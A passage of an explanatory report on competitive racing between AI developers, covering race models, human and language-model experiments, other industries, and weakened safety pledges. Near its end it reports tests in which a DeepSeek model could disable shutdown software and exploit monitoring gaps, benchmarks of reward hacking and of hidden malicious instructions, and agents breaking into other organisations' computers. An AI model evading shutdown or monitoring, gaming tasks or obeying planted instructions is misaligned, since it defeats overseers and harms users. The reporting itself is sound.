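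Sharing can also be conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A developer that publishes its weights gives its discoveries to everyone and gets no promise in return, so its government has less to offer in such a deal.

### Does it matter how many companies compete?

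*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread across more companies, more of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

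They also find that a company can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies expect to lose on average but race anyway. Dziuda, in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, explains that they race because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

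The number of companies also determines whether extra resources make them safer. Extra resources always bring AGI forward. They can also reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies, because each has more to spend on safety, but they increase it when there are many. Open release gives companies free methods and models, which work much like extra resources, and makes it easier for new companies to join the race. If there are already many companies, both effects would increase the risk.

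The result about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources. That assumption is reasonable for a country deciding whether its AI companies should merge, but less so for the international race, because Moonshot's computers and engineers would not otherwise have belonged to OpenAI. A new Chinese developer adds to the world's total spending on AI, so its effect could be different.

An earlier model by Polborn (2025) led to the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, we should worry less about how many developers open release brings into the race and more about whether any of them is more reckless than those already in it. Polborn helped write both papers, and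 their opposite results show how much the effect of adding competitors depends on the details of a model.

### Pacing under a shared risk

Companies that would all suffer from a disaster have some reason to hold back even without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the best AI model is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even if they pause, the risk remains until the threshold catches up.

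Two simple futures show what is at stake. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and can either race forever or stay level with safety. Let a be the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race, g the speed of safety as a fraction of the firms' top speed, r the discount rate (how much less the firms value profits for each year they must wait), and h a constant yearly risk of disaster above the threshold. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth

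racing = 1 / (r − a + h)

pacing = 1 / (r − g × a)

Pacing is worth more to the firms than racing when h is greater than (1 − g) × a, where h is the annual risk, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a is the annual growth in profits from racing. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the firms do better by pacing when the risk exceeds 5 per cent a year.

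Each firm might still be tempted to pull ahead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a lead does not last. They find that firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. In between, both are stable, and firms race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other.

Pacing is easier when firms are more patient and when safety advances faster. But racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. Firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

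In this model, pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a similar result in *Racing to Ruin* with different assumptions. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and a firm that stops cannot start again. When firms take longer to learn about each other's decisions, they push the technology further into danger.

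In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information is often harmful because each team chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond, which discourages a rival from trying to pull ahead. The second model seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which revise their plans constantly, although it has only two firms and there are more than two AI companies.

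Open release gives rivals only partial information about each other's progress. Anyone can test a published model, but the developer may have finished it months earlier and be working on a better one. The most important hidden progress is probably at the closed frontier laboratories, and open releases by developers behind them don't reveal it.

### How much of the racing comes from the prize?

Gan tries to measure what makes companies race faster than they would like to as a group. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves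 a company's chances of winning it.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the risk for a company to accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough. A company acting alone would require 0.75 per cent, because it counts only the third of the risk that it bears itself. It could also lose the prize by waiting, which adds about 7.5 per cent, for a total of about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times what the companies would require together.

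Gan then removes each cause of racing in turn:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the risk from its own research, but the prize remains | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

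Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, which makes the prize look like the main cause. Removing it after the other cause closes only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent. Because the two causes multiply each other, there is no single correct way to calculate how much of the gap each one causes.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest for the prize so that the companies would spend half their compute on research. That required a strong contest, because nothing else in the model could explain why companies would race so fast at such high risk.

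The companies may believe that the risk is lower. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the prize's average share falls to 44 per cent. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the uncounted risk explain the racing without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed. A company that shares those estimates could race this fast even if it did not care about beating its rivals.

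In Gan's main calculation, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of their compute used for research from 50 to 35 per cent, but the risk falls only from 75 to 57 per cent.

The most surprising result is that full openness slows the companies to the same pace as the common rule. If every company publishes all its findings immediately, they advance together and none can get ahead, so there is no contest for the prize. Each company's research also moves a shared frontier, so it brings the company only a third of the progress it would have had alone. The company now gets a third of the benefit and counts a third of the risk, so it weighs them as it would under the common rule.

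Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the opposite answer for companies that are exactly level, with the winner taking no precautions. The results differ because a company in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still get ahead by cutting safety, while in Gan's model safety spending is fixed and everyone immediately gets any advance.

Open release today is far from Gan's ideal. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals benefit too. As long as the leading American companies keep their best models closed, they can still race each other for the prize.

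### Does safety really cost speed?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety costs exactly one unit of performance. Suppose instead that it costs k units. The same four steps then give

s = D / (k × e)

With e = 0.5 and a lead D of 0.2, halving the safety penalty k raises the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If k falls to a quarter of its original value or less, the winner can be completely safe. If k is zero, the race is harmless however close it is. Openly released safety methods could reduce k, while openly released capabilities could reduce D. If both were halved, the winner's safety would stay at 0.4.

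For ordinary products, safety work may not slow companies down much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that AI companies' safety work is hard to separate from improvements to their products, so fierce competition should encourage them to invest in preventing many types of accident. Customers will soon abandon a coding assistant that deletes their files, for example. But the paper also argues that companies under pressure to grow quickly may neglect catastrophic risks. The assumption that safety slows development is probably most realistic for time-consuming work that customers don't notice, such as months of testing for rare and extreme failures.

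The models' predictions also depend on how much developers gain by being first. In Gan's calculation, cutting the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Free AI models may shrink the commercial prize, but they do little to reduce the military advantage that worries governments.

All of these models treat a disaster as something that happens to a developer while it races. They leave out deliberate misuse, including what other people might do with published weights after removing the safeguards. Their predictions also come from assumptions rather than observations of real developers, although researchers have had people play similar games in laboratories.

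### What open release changes

The table shows how open release would likely affect each input, and what the models imply if only that input changes. But open release changes several inputs at once, and no model here combines them all.

| Input | Likely effect of open release | Disaster becomes more likely | Disaster becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Rises, mostly behind the frontier | Armstrong and colleagues in most cases; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | Polborn; Armstrong and colleagues if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal |
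| Size of the lead | Shrinks | Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues if hostility is moderate or the follower starts far behind | Stafford and colleagues if hostility is high and the follower is already close; Gan if every company publishes at once |
| Knowledge of rivals | Improves for published models, but not for closed or unreleased ones | Armstrong and colleagues in most cases; Emery-Xu and colleagues if the race is highly decisive | Emery-Xu and colleagues in other races; Fudenberg and Koh |
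| Size of the prize | Commercial prize shrinks; military prize changes little | Han and colleagues if income along the way falls more than the final prize | Gan |
| Shared safety methods | Safety becomes cheaper or advances faster | Stafford and colleagues if the improvement is small and hostility is low | Armstrong and colleagues, with the cost of safety added; Fudenberg and Koh; Gan, though faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain |

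## What do experiments and other industries show about racing and accidents?

In experiments where people play development races for money, players often take risks, and they do so more often after a rival has. In industry, time pressure or competition has been associated with poorer protein research, riskier drug approvals, laxer vehicle inspections and more hospital deaths. But a later reform that made English hospitals compete seems to have saved lives, and American airlines did not become more dangerous when the government opened them to competition.

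### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited players online and paired them for a game, which 340 people finished. Each player ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Each pair played at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

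Players earned experimental currency units worth 2p each. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. These sums were much smaller than the prize of 100 units for the company that was ahead at the end. Tied players split the prize.

The danger was a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one, with this probability:

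chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. These rules make a single unsafe choice very attractive. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, a player could expect to earn the following number of units:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
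| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

One unsafe round puts a player half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe, which is enough to win the whole prize. The risk is worth taking even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, because playing unsafe in one round out of nine carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. But if both players reason this way and keep adding unsafe rounds, they end up in the bottom row.

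Players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. The researchers had also expected players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

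The higher figure in the 10 per cent group is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent of players in the 60 per cent group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a rival's safe choice would do so about 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one.

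The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included the player's first choice in the game. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

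The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. In the kind of regression they had planned, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall, the effects of imitation and falling behind both narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment is decent evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but only suggestive evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

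It also can't show that competition causes risk-taking, because every player had a rival. An earlier experiment, *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), included people who played alone. Players collected information before guessing the answer to a puzzle. Those who could lose to a faster rival collected less information than those who played alone, and they guessed wrong more often. That supports the idea that a race makes people hurry, though a wrong guess about a puzzle is very different from an industrial accident.

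### When language models play

In August 2026 a team that included both Fernández Domingos and Han gave the same game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
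| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the models played very differently from people. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, while people hardly responded to the risk level. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play, the human players showed every pattern, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three.

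The models also did what the prompt suggested. Some prompts described a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to their choices.

A model may not understand the game it is playing. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected earnings. Its choices could also depend on whether the letter P or Q stood for "safe". The larger models may do better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

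These results are therefore weak evidence of how people or companies behave in a race. They could be more relevant if companies let AI agents make development decisions, though those agents would have different instructions and far more information than this game provides.

The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added. The theorists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, but these races can't settle that question, because adding players also changed the earnings in each round and the length of the prompt.

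### What the games leave out

In both games, an unsafe company can harm only itself, and only if it wins or ties. A real developer can harm its customers and strangers even if it loses the race, so the temptation to take risks should be stronger in reality than in the games.

Other omissions could have the opposite effect. Players could not talk, agree on rules or build a reputation, and no regulator or insurer monitored them. They were members of the public who stood to win about £2 and saw their exact risk of a setback on the screen, whereas company directors have more to lose and usually don't know the risk.

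### Racing for protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion of the research.

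They studied about 16,000 structures from university and company scientists. For each one, they predicted how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The promising structures, which other scientists most wanted, were about 4 percentage points more likely to involve teams racing each other, from a baseline of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months faster, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

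Important proteins may simply be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure. This reduced the effect on quality by only about 10 per cent. They also compared projects led by the same scientist. The more promising ones were still of lower quality, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Structural-genomics groups provide a further check. These publicly funded teams try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care much less about publishing first. If promising proteins were simply harder to work on, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as steeply, but it fell less steeply.

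These groups also produced better structures on average, and took 0.6 years from collecting data to depositing the result, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists. Much of the difference in time is probably because other scientists usually wait until they have a paper ready before they deposit anything, whereas these groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures. The groups also worked on smaller, simpler structures, so the comparison is not strong evidence that scientists who do not race are both faster and more careful.

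In a survey experiment covering several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Scientists who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers describe hypothetical behavior, but they fit the pattern in the archive.

In Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), teams that came second in a scientific race received 21 per cent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. They still kept most of the reward, but the loss seems to be enough to make scientists hurry, so a race can affect quality even if it is not winner-take-all.

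Other teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody was hurt, so this is evidence about rushed work rather than accidents, and it comes from a field where someone can redo a bad result.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A study of American drug approvals measures something closer to physical harm. From 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compares drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The study counts a drug as having a serious safety problem if the drug later left the market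 for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe.

Carpenter's team first reported such problems for 14 per cent of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3 per cent of the others. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

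These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the drugs approved near a deadline had been as safe as the rest, we would expect about 4 problems among them, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs in over a decade. Because the counts are so small, a few missed warnings changed the second percentage a lot.

The difference may come from the drugs themselves rather than from haste. Reviewers take longer over drugs that worry them, so doubtful drugs may be more likely to still be under review at the deadline. Those drugs might have caused just as many problems if the FDA had taken another six months. The agency also had no rival, so the study is about time pressure rather than competition. It is still relevant to AI because a company that fixes a launch date to beat a competitor puts its safety testers under a similar deadline.

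### Competition without a finish line

Most companies compete for customers without racing towards one goal, and this can reduce safety when customers want something that harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

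Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, but other people also breathe the exhaust. Garages in busy areas might pass more cars because the cars there are cleaner, so the researchers accounted for differences between vehicles. The more convincing evidence is that garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which gives a garage with many competitors a reason to be lenient.

Competition between English hospitals has been both harmful and helpful. In the 1990s the government made hospitals compete for contracts with the public bodies that paid for treatment, and let them compete on price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found in *Competition and Quality* that in areas with more competition, waiting times fell but more patients died after heart attacks. Hospitals apparently shortened waits at the expense of patients' survival because buyers could see waiting times, but hospitals'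 death rates were not public until 1999.

In 2006 the government tried competition again. It fixed prices, let patients choose their hospital and gave them more information. This time competition seems to have saved lives. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had many hospitals to choose from with areas where they had few, before and after the reform. Where the market was 10 per cent less concentrated, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by about 3 per cent, at no extra cost.

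Critics pointed out that ambulances take most heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, so those patients did not choose where they were treated. Supporters replied that competition for other patients improves a hospital's management, which benefits everyone it treats. That is plausible, but the study does not measure this effect directly.

Competition among American airlines grew fiercer after 1978, but the rate of fatal accidents kept falling, as it had for decades. That year Congress let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes, and new companies entered the market. Many people expected airlines to save money on maintenance, but the government kept its safety rules, and a crash is very hard to hide. Aircraft were also improving, so we can't tell whether accidents would have fallen faster without the 1978 change.

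Financial pressure may still have made some airlines less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Competition may therefore be more dangerous when it leaves a company struggling to survive.

### Space and nuclear accidents

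The United States and the Soviet Union both lost crews in 1967 during their race to the Moon. In January, a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1. The official review board concentrated on the pure oxygen in the cabin, flammable materials, poor wiring and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. The board did not list the schedule as a cause in its main findings, but the race is one possible explanation for why engineers had left such obvious dangers in place.

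In April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 even though uncrewed test flights had gone badly. Its parachute failed and the cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, died. Claims that political leaders had forced the launch come largely from later memoirs. After the Apollo fire, NASA redesigned its spacecraft and flew no astronauts for about 20 months, but still reached the Moon first.

Official inquiries into both space shuttle disasters cited schedule pressure. The commission on the loss of Challenger in 1986 devoted a chapter to the strain of trying to reach 24 flights a year. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 criticised a fixed deadline for building part of the International Space Station. In both cases, NASA was mainly trying to keep its own promises, which shows that organisations can rush dangerously without racing a rival.

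The 1957 fire at Windscale in north-west England is the nuclear accident most clearly connected to a race. The reactor made material for British nuclear weapons, and the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing. The official inquiry blamed the way staff had heated the reactor and their lack of suitable instruments. The historian Lorna Arnold later stressed the demands that the weapons programme had placed on the plant.

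The main inquiries into Three Mile Island and Chernobyl blamed training, design and attitudes to safety, not a race. Such inquiries cannot show how often racing causes accidents, because nobody investigates the rushed projects that ended without an accident. They may also miss pressure that nobody wrote down, or that a government preferred not to discuss.

### When racing raised harm

Three conditions recur in these studies. Quality was hard to see or brought little reward, speed or being first did bring a reward, and other people bore much of the cost:

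| Case | Did good quality bring a reward? | Did speed bring a reward? | Who bore most of the cost? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Less than publishing first | Yes | Later researchers and their funders | Lower quality |
| Drugs near a deadline | Not immediately, since problems appeared later | Yes | Patients | More safety problems, in a small sample |
| Emissions tests | No, drivers wanted leniency | No | The public | More lenient tests |
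| Hospitals in the 1990s | Little, since death rates were not public | Partly, through shorter waits | Patients | More deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Yes | Partly | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| Airlines after 1978 | Yes, since crashes were public and safety rules remained | No | Passengers, crews and airlines | No increase in accidents |

Of the three conditions, the reward for quality best separates the harmful cases from the others. Patients suffered the consequences of poor care in both periods of hospital competition, but deaths rose with competition when hospitals could gain by cutting quality in ways patients couldn't see, and fell with it when prices were fixed and patients had more information. Measuring quality is not enough by itself. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality score, but scientists still rush because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first.

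Competition can cause harm without a prize for being first, as it did among New York's garages. Competitors can also act unsafely when only they stand to lose. Players in the laboratory race risked only their own earnings and still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Six cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters. The governments that changed how hospitals and airlines competed also changed other things at the same time, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate.

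All three conditions could apply to AI. Customers rarely see serious but uncommon failures, a head start brings in money, and many of the people an accident might hurt are not the developer's customers. Open release could make quality easier to judge, since outsiders can test the weights. But that would make developers more careful only if users then avoided the models that did badly.

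## Have AI developers cut safety work under competition, and have accidents followed?

People who warn against racing usually describe a chain of events in which competition leads a developer to do less safety work and an accident follows. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, write that race dynamics create pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. A real case fully supports this argument only if it passes a three-part test:

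- The developer reduced its safety work.
- Competition was the reason.
- An accident resulted.

No publicly known accident involving a large language model has been clearly traced to a developer cutting safety work under competition. Developers have shortened safety tests and weakened safety promises, sometimes openly citing rivals as the reason, and their models have broken into other organisations' computers. But there is little evidence that the shorter tests or weaker promises caused the break-ins.

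### Tests, reports and staff

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. Staff said they felt pressured, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch was stressful but that it had not cut corners.

The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI moved the date forward to beat Google, and that the model then encouraged their son's self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. No other language-model case comes as close to passing the whole test, but the claim about OpenAI's motive comes from one side in a lawsuit. Longer testing might also have missed a fault that appeared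 only over months of conversation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied. These suits may eventually produce better evidence, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that competitive pressure had led OpenAI to give staff and outside testers days to check new models, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, since an automated test can cover in an hour what once took a week. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

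Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took more than a month to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report is weak evidence of less testing, because these companies may have tested on time but written up the results slowly.

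AI developers do not seem to publish yearly figures for safety spending and staff, which would be the best evidence, so we have only scattered reports. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. It dissolved the team the following May, after both team leaders had left. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised compute. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, later estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on long-term safety had fallen from about 30 to 16.

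That was a real reduction at one company, although some people chose to leave. Anthropic, by contrast, temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Neither figure shows whether safety's share of the industry's work is rising or falling.

### Weaker promises

Competition as a motive is easiest to document in the companies' written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

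An open-weight release might be enough to trigger this clause. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so OpenAI could argue that a sufficiently dangerous open model lacks comparable safeguards. One company's open release could therefore lead directly to lower standards at another. OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders should be able to tell if it happens.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its rivals did. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

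The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges too. Its reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

A careful developer can reasonably attach conditions to a pledge, because stopping while a careless rival overtakes it may leave everyone less safe. But if every company makes its caution depend on the others, the pledges bind nobody while the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

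A weaker promise is not itself a cut in safety work, because Anthropic could drop the pledge and still run the same tests. These policies meet the second part of the test better than any other evidence, and they make later cuts easier to justify, but no one has traced an accident to them.

### What open-weight developers publish

Chinese developers, who release most of the leading open-weight models, publish very few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models, nine of which had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese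 developer with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

The 3.6 per cent figure overstates the gap. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes, so a company that released a model in eight sizes and tested only the main one could score one out of eight. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking the companies by these figures or assuming that models without published results had not been tested. DeepSeek, for instance, says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major releases.

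The Future of Life Institute grades companies in both countries. For the July 2026 grades, seven outside experts reviewed nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June. They did not review Moonshot.

| Developer | Release of its main models | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed | C | 2.28 | C+ |
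| Google DeepMind | Mostly closed | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | Mixed | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Mostly open | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | Mixed | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Mostly closed | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | Open | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Mostly open | F | 0.33 | F |

All four developers with an F for risk assessment release many open-weight models. The experts relied on public documents and a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, so some of the low grades may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of testing. They noted that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no full safety framework of their own. Z.ai and Concordia AI did propose a risk framework for open-weight models in 2026.

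Tests of the models themselves show more mixed results. In October 2026 the Chinese company Fangcun AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to leading closed ones in several areas. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Fangcun's chief executive said these problems were common to large models. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, which may explain why its account is more favourable than AsiaOne's.

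The American start-up Gray Swan launched a wider comparison in December. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also had high rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent.

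When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open Nvidia model. Google had the best model on this test and a very poor one on another, so a company's general approach to safety does not determine how each of its models behaves.

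None of this shows that open-weight developers reduced their safety work. DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions, but the Institute had added two indicators, and DeepSeek is not known to have tested more in any earlier period. Competition, a lack of legal pressure, or both may have kept its safety work small from the start. China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. The White House also does not ask developers of American open-weight models to submit them for testing.

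### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

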